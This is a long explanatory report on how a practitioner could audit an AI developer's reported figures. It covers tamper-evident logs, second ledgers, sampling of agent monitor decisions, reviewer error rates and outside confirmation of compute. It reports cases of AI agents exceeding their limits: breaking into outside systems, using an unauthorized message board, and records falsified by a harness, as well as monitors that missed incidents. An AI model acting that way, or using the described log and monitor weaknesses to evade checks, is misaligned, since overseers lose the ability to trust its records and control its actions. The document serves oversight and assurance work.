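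Auditing controls saves the most work for figures that a company produces continuously and in bulk, such as chip-hours and counts of agent decisions, because one set of controls handles every record. It saves little for a speedup estimate that a few researchers make once a year, since the practitioner could examine the estimate directly. A developer that won't publish its compute split could still publish an opinion on the controls behind it.

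An opinion on controls alone is still a weak substitute for an opinion on the figure. Users want to know whether the share is 6%, and a clean opinion on controls doesn't establish that. In the 2023 study, about two thirds of the companies that later restated their accounts had received a clean opinion on their controls. A 404 opinion also describes the controls on one day, whereas a quarterly share depends on how they worked throughout the quarter. For the safety share, the practitioner should therefore test controls across the whole quarter and use the results to support an opinion on the number.

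She also needs a system that has been running long enough to test. Under AS 2201, an auditor can rely on a new control only after it has operated for a sufficient period. A monthly review that began in August would have run only twice by the end of September. The standard also treats changes in the volume or nature of transactions as a source of risk, and AI developers change quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that major model releases come about every 110 days and that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year.

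Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance at AI developers mostly covers tests of particular models and security certifications, and they found little evidence that it extends to organisational controls. They analysed options and did not inspect any company, so developers may have better controls than outsiders can see. They suggest an internal audit function that reports to the board, possibly staffed by both employees and outside specialists. They rate audits of systems such as logging and access controls as cheaper than audits of models, partly because ordinary IT audit skills transfer well.

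A developer could start by having its managers assess the controls over one figure, as Section 404(a) does. Its internal auditors could then test those controls for several quarters before an outside practitioner examines them. AS 2201 lets an outside auditor use the work of internal auditors who are competent and objective, but requires her to do more of the work herself where the risk is higher. For the safety share, she would probably still want to classify the largest projects herself.

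## Keeping usage and compute records that cannot be changed unnoticed

Almost every control over the safety share depends on the scheduler's database. Project leads review lists drawn from it, finance adds up the hours in it, and the practitioner picks jobs from it to trace. If an engineer can edit the database without leaving a record of the change, a false figure can pass all of these checks. The practitioner therefore has to test the system that holds the records before relying on them.

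### IT general controls

IT general controls govern who can use a computer system, how its software changes, and how it runs from day to day. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them, including IT general controls where they apply. For a developer's three million job records, the auditor would mostly test the controls. The Center for Audit Quality notes that controls that use system reports depend partly on the controls over those reports. For example, a project lead checking a list of jobs can't notice a wrongly tagged job that is missing from the list.

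Suppose the practitioner first checks who can edit job records. She takes the list of accounts with that access from the system itself, not from a manager, and compares it with the staff list. She finds that 40 engineers can change a job's project tag after the job has run. Any of them could relabel more than 60,000 chip-hours, her error limit, as safety work. She then asks whether the system records each tag change and whether anyone reviews those changes.

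Next she looks at program changes. If a programmer alters how the scheduler counts hours for interrupted jobs, the reported figure changes even though nobody has edited a record, so she checks that someone else approved and tested each change. For operations, she asks what happens when a cluster fails to send its nightly records to the central database, and who would notice.

Finally, she tests the report behind the published figure. If the developer exported its three million records to a spreadsheet program that holds about one million rows, most of the quarter's records would be missing. She can catch this by comparing the spreadsheet's row count and total chip-hours with the database's. She also reads the query, since a filter for one region would leave out the others.

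Weak access controls are usually worse than a faulty report. The developer can rerun a report, but if 40 people could edit the tags all quarter without leaving a record, every tag is in doubt.

Records from outside the company need similar care if the auditor received them through the company. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) covers such records when they arrive electronically. The auditor has to test whether the company modified them, or test the company's controls over receiving and processing them. For a cloud provider's usage file, asking the provider for a second copy may be simpler.

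### What SOC reports cover

A practitioner usually can't test the controls inside a cloud company that serves thousands of customers, so the company hires its own auditor and gives customers a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial reporting, and SOC 2 reports cover controls over data security, with optional sections on matters such as availability and confidentiality. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period.

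Neither kind of SOC report gives an opinion on a customer's chip-hours. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* relays the regulator's advice that the auditor should do further work if a SOC report gives no evidence on the accuracy and completeness of the information. A SOC report also assumes that customers run certain controls of their own, such as removing the accounts of people who leave. It may exclude the provider's subcontractors, and the period it covers may end before the quarter does.

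A developer's own SOC 2 report can also mislead by covering the product that customers use but not the research clusters, since developers mostly obtain these reports to reassure customers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a checklist for security audits, tells auditors to confirm that training environments are in scope.

### Hash chains

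Even with good access controls, some administrators can edit the records. Tamper-evident logging lets other people detect these edits, though it doesn't prevent them.

Records that cannot be changed unnoticed rely on hash functions, which turn any input into a short code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

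In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator changes the project recorded in entry 3, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. Correcting entry 4 changes its hash too, so the administrator must also correct entry 5 and every later entry. The chain is then consistent again, and nobody could detect the rewrite from the log alone. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, therefore lets operators store the latest hash on an outside system.

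In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these layers on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. A chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, missing only those at the last entry, because no later entry refers to it. It never exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log for different readers. After the researchers posted hashes to a public blockchain, they detected all ten forks. These results mostly confirm that the mathematics works as designed, and are little evidence of how a real company's log would fare.

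A chain is also slow to check. To confirm that the first of a billion entries is still there, a practitioner would need a 32-byte hash for every later entry, about 32 gigabytes in total.

### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a tree instead. They assumed that nobody could trust the log's operator, and that auditors would keep challenging it to prove that entries were still present and that the log was consistent with its earlier state. The underlying structure is a Merkle tree. With eight entries it looks like this:

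| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h12345678 |
| Fours | h1234, h5678 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

Each hash above the bottom level is the hash of the two below it (h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 together), so changing any entry changes the root.

Suppose the practitioner holds the root and wants to know whether the log contains job record 6. The developer gives her the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes h5, h78 and h1234. She hashes the record to get h6 and combines it with h5 to get h56. She then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h5678 with h1234 to get a root. If this matches the root she holds, the record is in the log and hasn't changed since the developer gave her the root.

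The developer should also sign each root, along with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, stops the developer from later denying that it issued that root.

Logs grow, so she also needs to know that a new tree extends the old one. Suppose she received a tree head when the log had six entries, and its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. When the log reaches eight entries, the developer gives her a consistency proof consisting of h1234, h56 and h78. She combines the first two and compares the result with the old root. She then combines h56 with h78, and h1234 with the result, and compares that with the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If the developer had altered entry 3 in the meantime, h1234 would be different and she couldn't reproduce both roots.

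Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to an inclusion proof, so eight entries need three hashes and a billion need 30. With a billion entries, the proof takes 960 bytes, compared with up to 32 gigabytes for a hash chain.

Keeping such a log also takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach measured over 1,750 events a second on their 2009 prototype. Anthropic's monitors handled more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 370 a second on average if the total was close to a billion. The prototype could have kept up with that average, though perhaps not with peak loads.

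The best-known use of such records is Certificate Transparency, which the internet standards body IETF set out in *RFC 6962*. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine. Certificate Transparency logs make these certificates public, so a bank can search them for any that someone else obtained in its name. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same design to the actions of AI agents. But a developer won't publish its agents' actions or its job records, so the practitioner has to look for suspicious entries on behalf of outsiders.

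### Outside witnesses

A developer could still show one tree to the practitioner and another to a regulator, each with valid proofs. Laurie, a co-author of the Certificate Transparency standard, explained in a draft revision that people can catch this by comparing roots. At least two outsiders should therefore receive the same tree heads. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same argument about agent logs, that users still have to trust an operator that runs the log within its own systems.

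The witnesses could be the practitioner and a regulator, or a timestamping service that signs a hash together with the time. Witnesses learn almost nothing from a root, so the developer reveals no secrets. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events, and argue that this suits parties who have not agreed on whom to trust. They accept that a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor, which is always the case in an assurance engagement.

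The developer needs to send tree heads on a fixed schedule. If it sends one every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour's entries unnoticed, but being able to send them late would give it extra time to edit.

### What an unchanged log leaves open

These proofs apply only to entries in the log. If an entry has the wrong project tag, the log preserves the error, and if an engineer runs a job outside the scheduler, the log has no entry for it.

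*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an agent's own log can't show that no entries are missing. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and the auditor sees only the agent's log, in which every email has an approval. A second company could have an identical log even though its agent sent one more email without approval and didn't record it. The auditor sees the same evidence in both cases, so she can't conclude that the claim is true in either. Signatures don't help, because both logs carry valid ones. She needs a record from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the mail server, and she needs to know that no email can bypass that server.

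The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate and that the agent's log may omit things but never invents them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay*. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and usually records what happened. The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness falsify 28 records, omitting a reply in half and inventing a sentence in the others. All 28 passed the hash-chain check.

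Reading records carefully was much less effective than comparing them with a second record. In a separate test, panels of three people judged a set of records, some of which the researchers had subtly altered. By majority vote, the panels identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the genuine ones.

To address this, the researchers kept a second ledger outside the harness, which recorded the messages between harness and model and the processes that ran on the machine. They then compared it with the harness's own record. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted by the harness, and anything only in the harness's record was probably invented. Using rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The ledger also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its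 records on 19 of its 28 runs in that test, without any tampering. A developer that counted agent actions from such records would report too few.

This is strong evidence that a second writer helps, but the tasks lasted at most seven minutes and the comparison needs tuning. On an earlier set of records, the rules set in advance wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exemptions after reading the records. A practitioner would probably face many false alarms when first applying the method to a developer's own log format.

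Dai and colleagues checked the ledger in that test against the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched. An auditor would also lack this safeguard when a developer runs its own models, because the developer is then the provider and its copy isn't independent. Someone else would have to hold the second ledger, or at least its tree heads.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts for every workload in a data centre. The compute recorded on them would have to add up to the centre's full capacity, so a missing job would show up as unexplained capacity.

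### Clocks, retention and confidentiality

Clock errors can make an unaltered record misleading. In an example from Zhao, one server records a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, and the mail server records its delivery at 10:02:15. If the mail server's clock ran five seconds slow, it would record the delivery at 10:02:10, and the email would seem to have been delivered before anyone approved it. Hash chains don't prevent this, because they establish the order of entries within one log but not between two.

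Clocks also affect cut-off. If a cluster keeps its records in California time and the developer reads them as universal time, the third quarter will start and end seven hours late. The errors cancel if the workload is steady, but a large job that ran on the evening of 30 June in California would be left out of the quarter's total. The Cloud Security Alliance's checklist includes a central time source and a defined limit on clock drift.

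The developer has to keep the records at least until the practitioner finishes, and longer if it might restate earlier years. An SC Media column on AI security testing describes a situation in which the logs have expired and nobody recorded which runs used a faulty configuration.

Agent logs may also contain personal data that the developer has to delete. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive part of each entry and later erases it, but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision, so the chain can still be verified. The remaining records are enough to check a count of blocked decisions, but not the AI-led share of research, because nobody can regrade a conversation after its text has been erased.

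Hashes also let a developer disclose records selectively. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own decryption key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. However, anyone who obtained the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, could read everything in it. The developer should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short, predictable entry and confirm the guess by checking that its hash matches.

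### Separating agents from their records

Accountants separate duties so that the person who approves a payment isn't the one who makes it. AI agents need the same separation because they may be able to reach the systems that hold their own records. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents also communicated through an unauthorized message board. A practitioner therefore can't assume that an agent's official log is complete or that the agent couldn't change it.

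*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. It recommends that only the software running the agent (the harness) should be able to write to the log, and that nobody should be able to overwrite existing entries. The harness would still control its own record, so a separate service should keep the second ledger under an account that neither the agents nor the harness can use. Dai and colleagues did this and also forced all outside traffic through the logging service. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs, but these were short coding tasks and are weak evidence about more capable agents with more time.

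Restricting access to the log isn't enough if agents also write software for the developer, because an agent that can change the logging program can change what gets recorded without opening the log. Someone outside the team that uses the agents should therefore approve every change to that program, and the practitioner should include agents' accounts when she tests access. Staff whose safety share is under examination shouldn't run the log used to calculate it.

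### The minimum record set

Zhao notes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but doesn't specify which records a practitioner would need to prove a particular claim. A developer's internal research tools may not count as high-risk.

Published proposals disagree about how much to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for recording agents' reasoning, including the plans they rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because its form varies between models and it raises privacy concerns. A minimum set for assurance can probably leave it out too, since none of the three running figures depends on it. People's instructions and corrections to the agents matter much more for the AI-led share.

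| Record | Who should write it | Minimum contents |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Scheduler | Job number, who or what submitted it, project tag and any changes to it, cluster, chip type and number, start and end in universal time |
| Chip activity | Data-centre operator | Machine number and hours in use, including work outside the scheduler |
| Agent actions | Harness | Agent and model version, task, action with its exact details, result, time, and the person or agent that assigned the task |
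| Second ledger | Service that agents can't alter | Every model call and outside action, with an identifier that matches the harness's record |
| Human input | Messaging and coding tools | Instructions, corrections and approvals, linked to the task |
| Monitoring decisions | Monitoring system | Action reviewed, verdict, version of the monitor, and the outcome of any human review |
| Access and changes | Identity system and code repository | Who could edit records or logging software, what they changed, who approved it, and the query behind the published figure |
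| Tree heads | Logging service, with copies held by two outsiders | Number of entries, time, root and signature |
| Known gaps | Operations staff | Outages, lost or deleted records, and clock failures, with dates |

If the list of gaps includes a day of lost records, the practitioner should treat it as missing evidence, not as proof that something went wrong. She would then decide whether the gap is large enough that she needs to qualify her conclusion.

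The developer has to start keeping these records before the reporting period begins. If no outsider receives a tree head until October, an auditor can't use it to tell whether someone edited July's entries in August.

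## Sampling the logs of AI agents

An unaltered log can still be far too long to read. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working about six hours for every hour employees worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their own agents produce. A practitioner therefore has to judge the log from a sample, as auditors do with invoices.

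### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An online monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the month's billion-plus decisions. A second, offline system later reads transcripts of what the agents did. It flags about 100,000 transcripts each week for further automated review, and only about 50 of those reach a person.

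Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three measures, which are coverage, latency and escalation rate. These are roughly the share of actions monitored, how long the monitors take, and how often they raise an alarm.

A practitioner would start by checking whether the reported figures are consistent. A billion decisions by 30,000 agents over 31 days is one decision per agent every 80 seconds, which seems plausible. The offline system flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, so 100,000 flags a week implies 50 to 100 million transcripts. But the agents make only about 226 million decisions a week, or between two and five per transcript, which is puzzling. Perhaps one task produces many transcripts, or the offline system covers more than these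 agents. The practitioner would need to find out before drawing a sample.

### Population and sampling unit

The international standard on audit sampling is ISA 530, which Ireland has adopted as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). It defines the population as all the data the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, and the sampling units as the individual items in it. For Anthropic's monitor, the population might be every decision the monitor allowed in August, and each decision would be a sampling unit.

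An AI agent's error rate depends on whether errors are counted per task or per decision. If each task involves 100 decisions and one task in ten contains a single bad decision, the error rate is 10% of tasks but 0.1% of decisions. A developer could truthfully publish either figure.

The auditor must also get evidence that the population is complete. The American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, requires her to look for omitted items in a source that would include them. For agents, that source could be a second ledger kept outside the harness.

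Such gaps in logs do occur. For almost a year, Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on conversations from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. These were contractors' chats, not agent logs, but sampling the log of flagged traffic would not have revealed the missing records.

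Anthropic later acknowledged that its first search for test runs in which Claude had accidentally had internet access missed a set of transcripts. One of them contained a fourth case of Claude breaking into outside systems.

### How many items to check

Auditors use attribute sampling for yes-or-no properties, such as whether someone approved a payment. Suppose a developer has a rule that a person must approve an agent's request to delete data. The practitioner sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest rate of unapproved deletions at which she could still rely on this control. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if she relies on it heavily, and 10% or more if she has other evidence.

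She then decides how much sampling risk to accept, that is, the risk that the sample leads her to a different conclusion than checking everything would. She is mainly concerned about wrongly accepting a bad control, because wrongly doubting a good one usually just means more work.

Suppose she accepts a 5% risk. If exactly 5% of deletions lack approval, each one she picks at random has a 95% chance of being fine, and the chance that all of *n* deletions are fine is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. She needs this chance to be no more than 5%. In general:

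(1 − rate)^n ≤ risk

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest sample that works:

n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − rate)

Here that is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so she needs to sample 59 deletions. If all 59 have approval, she can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of unapproved deletions is under 5%. The PCAOB's example uses a sample of 60.

The formula doesn't include the size of the population. As long as she chooses at random, 59 clean items support the same conclusion about a billion deletions as about ten thousand.

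A sample of 59 allows no failures, though. If 1% of deletions lack approval, which is well within her limit, she still has a 45% chance of finding at least one. To allow for one failure she would need 93 items, and a control with a 1% failure rate would then pass about three times in four. This is why auditors estimate the expected failure rate first and take a larger sample when it is higher. If they expect too many failures, they normally don't test the control.

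If an item's documentation is missing and no other procedure is suitable, IAASA requires the practitioner to treat the item as a failure. A developer that deletes transcripts after a month could therefore fail the test even if its agents behaved perfectly.

### Testing a rate of one in 47,000

A low block rate may only mean that the monitor is lenient, so the practitioner has to sample the actions it allowed and estimate how many it should have blocked.

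Suppose she wants to show that the monitor misses fewer violations than it blocks. The miss rate must then be below one in 47,000, and the formula gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/47,000) ≈ 141,000

For rates this small, an auditor can find the sample size she needs by dividing three by the rate. Here that is 141,000 decisions, all of which would have to be clean. At two minutes each, one reviewer working full time would need more than two years to check them.

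Even that result would be consistent with up to 21,000 missed violations in August. Assuming that every block was justified, it would show only that the monitor catches at least half of all violations. To show that it catches nine in ten, she would have to establish that the miss rate is below one in 423,000, which takes a sample of almost 1.3 million decisions with no missed violations.

It also wouldn't test whether the log is complete, because decisions made by agents on an unmonitored platform would never be in the population being sampled.

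### Giving some items a better chance

Auditors can learn more from a sample by choosing large or risky items more often. In monetary-unit sampling, each dollar is a sampling unit, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be chosen as a $100 one.

The same method works for compute, with the chip-hour in place of the dollar. In the earlier example, a developer reported 1.2 million chip-hours of safety work, and the practitioner planned her tests around an error of 45,000. She divides this by three to get an interval of 15,000. She then lines up all the jobs, picks a random starting point in the first 15,000 chip-hours, and selects the job at that point and at every 15,000th chip-hour after it, making 80 selections. A job that used 150 chip-hours has a 1% chance of being chosen, and any job that used 15,000 or more is certain to be.

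Suppose the developer reported a sampled job as 1,000 chip-hours of safety work, but 400 of them went to capability work. The auditor applies that 40% error rate to the sampling interval of 15,000 chip-hours and projects an error of 6,000 chip-hours. The method is good at finding overstatement but poor at finding understatement, because safety work that the developer labelled as capability work isn't on the list the auditor samples from.

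Agent decisions have no natural unit of size. Reading a file and deleting a database each count as one decision, so the practitioner has to weight decisions by risk instead. She can do this by stratifying, which means dividing the decisions into groups and sampling each group separately.

Suppose that 10 million of the billion decisions involve sending data outside the company, deleting records or changing permissions, and that the monitor missed 20,000 violations, 18,000 of them in this group. A random sample of 10,000 from the whole billion would have only an 18% chance of including even one missed violation. A random sample of 10,000 from the risky group would include about 18.

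But she can extrapolate from those 18 only to the risky group. If she moved 1,000 of her 10,000 checks to the other 990 million decisions and found no violations, there could still be almost 3 million among them. Risk-weighting therefore helps her find violations but gives only a weak upper limit on their total number. For the routine group she would need other evidence, such as a test showing that an agent with read-only access can't send data anywhere.

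She should also define the groups by facts, such as which tool the agent used, not by the monitor's suspicion scores. If the monitor can't detect a kind of violation, its scores will put those cases in the low-risk group, which she would hardly sample.

### Decisions from the same task

The sample-size formula assumes that each item is independent evidence. This holds if the practitioner picks single decisions at random from the whole month. But a reviewer usually has to read the surrounding transcript to judge one decision, so it is tempting to judge every other decision in that transcript too.

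Decisions in one transcript tend to resemble each other. An agent that has misunderstood its permissions at step 10 will probably still misunderstand them at step 60. Auditors face the same problem with invoices, and IAASA warns that a block of consecutive items is rarely a suitable sample because neighbouring items tend to be alike.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

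Here *m* is the number of decisions sampled from each task, and ρ (rho) measures how alike those decisions are. It is 0 if decisions from the same task are no more alike than decisions from different tasks, and 1 if each task's decisions are all good or all bad.

Suppose the practitioner reaches 141,000 decisions by reading 1,410 transcripts with 100 decisions each, and the correlation between decisions in the same transcript, ρ, is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so her sample is equivalent to about 12,900 independent decisions. If all the decisions are clean, they support a miss rate below about one in 4,300, compared with one in 47,000 if all 141,000 were independent.

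This is only an approximation for such rare events, and she would struggle to estimate ρ, since a clean sample contains no violations to compare. The cautious option is to count tasks. If 1,410 transcripts chosen at random were all clean, she could say that fewer than one task in 470 contains a violation, whatever the value of ρ.

The internet incidents at Anthropic are a real example of clustering. They involved seven runs, all from tests built by one outside partner, and four of the runs repeated the same test and attacked the same target. An estimate of how often Claude causes such incidents should therefore count them as far fewer than seven independent events.

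Clustering can also help, because the practitioner can use a common cause to decide where to look for more errors. If several failures share a feature, such as a supplier or a week, she can check every item with that feature. The developer may prefer to call a failure an anomaly, but ISA 530 allows this only in extremely rare circumstances, after the auditor has done enough extra work to be highly certain that the error isn't representative of the rest.

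### When the reviewer is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer recognises every violation she sees. Auditors use the term "non-sampling risk" for the chance that she doesn't, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The PCAOB considers that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That may be true for invoices, but an agent's actions are harder to judge, and there are so many of them that an AI model will probably do most of the reviewing.

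Two rates describe a reviewer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that she recognises, and specificity is the share of other items that she correctly leaves alone. The share she observes consists of the true cases she catches plus the false alarms:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

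Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads also depends on sorting records into categories, so classification errors can distort it. If the observed share is 26% and the reviewer correctly classifies 90% of the work Claude leads and 90% of the rest, the true share is (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 20%. For example, if Claude led 200 of 1,000 pieces of work, the reviewer would recognise 180 of them and wrongly count 80 of the other 800, for a total of 260.

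The 90% is only an illustration, and Anthropic's February figure casts some doubt on it. At 90% specificity, the observed share would be at least 10%, yet Anthropic reported less than 1%. If it graded both months the same way, specificity must have been above 99% in February. At 99% specificity and 90% sensitivity, an observed 26% would mean a true share of 28%, so correcting for grading errors can raise the estimate as well as lower it. Specificity may have fallen since then, because close calls probably became more common as Claude took on more of the work.

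The practitioner has to estimate the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, which adds uncertainty. If she tested specificity on 100 items and the reviewer got 90 right, the true specificity could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, the corrected share would range from 14% to 26%.

For rare events, the correction fails. Anthropic has published error rates for a system in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation just after replying. On one model, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Suppose a reviewer with those error rates read a million agent decisions, of which one in 47,000, or about 21, were violations. It would find about 17 of them and raise about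 10,000 false alarms. If its false-positive rate were really 0.9%, it would raise 1,000 fewer false alarms, almost 50 times the number of real violations, so nobody could estimate that number from the total number of flagged decisions.

An AI reviewer can still narrow the search, with people checking what it flags, but someone also has to find out what it misses. Anthropic's 78% figure is only a partial measure of this because the comparison was with another classifier, so it leaves out any harmful conversation that both systems missed.

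Planting known violations is a better test, and the sample-size formula applies here too. If the reviewer catches all 59 planted cases, the practitioner can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 5% of similar cases. The result may not hold for other kinds of violation, and whoever plants the cases may not think of the kinds that matter.

AI reviewers also make mistakes that an outsider might not expect. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the internet incidents. New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious one, because the model had argued that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and the live monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

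Running such a monitor again would probably produce the same mistake. The practitioner could instead have one reviewer judge the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning, and compare the results. She should also have people grade a random sample without seeing the AI's answers. People make mistakes too. In a study by Dai and colleagues, panels spotted only 37% of altered records.

### Which log figures a practitioner could attest

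An auditor needs to sample the logs only for checks that require judgement. A computer can match all the log entries with those in a second ledger, even if there are a billion of them.

A sample can't establish that the monitor screens 100% of actions. If a sample of 30,000 contains no unscreened actions, it supports coverage above 99.99%, but a billion actions could still include up to 100,000 unscreened ones. Matching every action to a verdict from the monitor would settle the question for that platform, provided that the agents can't act outside the ledger.

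| Figure | Evidence | Could she attest to it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Full match with a second ledger | Yes, if the ledger exists |
| Coverage | Full match of actions to verdicts | Yes, for a named platform |
| Time the monitor takes | Timestamps from both systems | Yes, if the clocks agree |
| Block rate | Recount of verdicts | Yes, if the developer defines "decision" and "block" |
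| Cases sent to people | Review team's own tickets | Yes |
| Allowed decisions that broke a written rule | Random sample, reviewers with tested error rates | In part, for concrete rules and rates that aren't too low |
| Allowed decisions that were harmless | Reviewers' opinions | No |
| What the agent intended | The agent's own account | No |

Which of the last three rows applies depends on how the developer words the rule. Two reviewers could check "the agent sent no data to an address outside the approved list" and agree on the answer. They would have to predict consequences to check "the agent did nothing harmful", because a change to one line of code may do no damage for months.

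An agent's intent is even harder to verify, because a log contains only what the agent did and wrote. In July, Anthropic stated that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the model had repeatedly written. After more analysis, the company concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. A practitioner could confirm that the model wrote those statements, but has no procedure for confirming that they reflected what it believed.

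## Checking reported compute against outside evidence

Sampling a developer's own records can't reveal a cluster that is missing from them. To find such omissions, auditors use evidence from outside the company. They compare the reported figure with an estimate based on independent data, or they ask a supplier or bank to state the figure. Both methods work fairly well for checking a developer's total compute but badly for checking how the developer divides it.

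### Predicting the figure

Auditors call the first method an analytical procedure. The international standard, ISA 520, and the American one, AS 2305, describe similar steps. The auditor predicts the figure from data she has reason to trust, decides how large a difference she will accept without investigating, and follows up anything larger.

Suppose Corbel reports wage costs of $18.9 million. Its pension provider's records show 400 employees, and its pay agreement implies an average wage of $45,000, so the auditor expects $18 million. The gap is $900,000, and the most she will accept is $700,000. The finance manager says the difference is overtime. ISA 520 requires her to get evidence for such explanations, so she checks the timesheets and finds $250,000 of overtime. The remaining $650,000 is unexplained but within her limit.

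The data behind the prediction must be independent of the figure being checked. If the headcount came from the payroll department, an invented employee would inflate both the prediction and the reported figure. The prediction must also be precise. If average pay could be anywhere from $40,000 to $50,000, the prediction would range from $16 million to $20 million, and a gap of $900,000 would not be evidence of an error. Under AS 2305, analytical procedures alone are unlikely to provide enough evidence for significant risks.

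### Asking the supplier

The second method is external confirmation, in which the auditor asks an outside party, such as the company's bank, to state a fact in writing. ISA 505 covers it internationally. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor must choose the items to confirm and exchange requests and replies directly with the outside party.

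The collapse of Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, shows why auditors should not rely on a company for the address of its bank. Its chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, stole customers' money for almost 20 years. He forged bank statements that gave his own post office box as the bank's address. The auditors posted their requests to confirm the balance themselves, but they used the address the company gave them. Wasendorf filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted the form back. By 2012 the company was reporting more than $200 million in an account that held about $5 million. The fraud ended that summer, after the industry's self-regulator moved to an electronic system that sent requests straight to the banks.

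Auditors kept making related mistakes. The Federal Register notice of the new standard (2023) mentions continued inspection findings, and enforcement cases over auditors who lost control of the confirmation process. Some had not verified where electronic replies came from, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2023). AS 2310 lists signs of interference, such as an unsigned reply or one from a different address. It treats a purely oral answer as no answer. An auditor who uses an electronic intermediary must also check that the company can't override the intermediary's controls.

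A practitioner checking a developer's reported compute would write to each of its cloud providers. She should leave the amount blank and ask for chip-hours by type of chip, for exact dates, across every account the developer or its subsidiaries hold. According to the PCAOB, a blank form may give more reliable evidence than one that states the amount, though fewer recipients may reply. She should also write to large providers the developer did not list, since it may have left out a cluster, much as a company may leave out a loan. A provider without a contract can answer zero.

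AS 2310 tells auditors to consider whether the outside party is free of bias. Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and own part of the company, so they may not be fully impartial. Their replies to a verifier would still be useful, but the verifier should compare them with payments and electricity use.

### A year of 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer reports that it used 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year on 100,000 rented Nvidia H100 chips. The calculation is:

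100,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 35% × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^27

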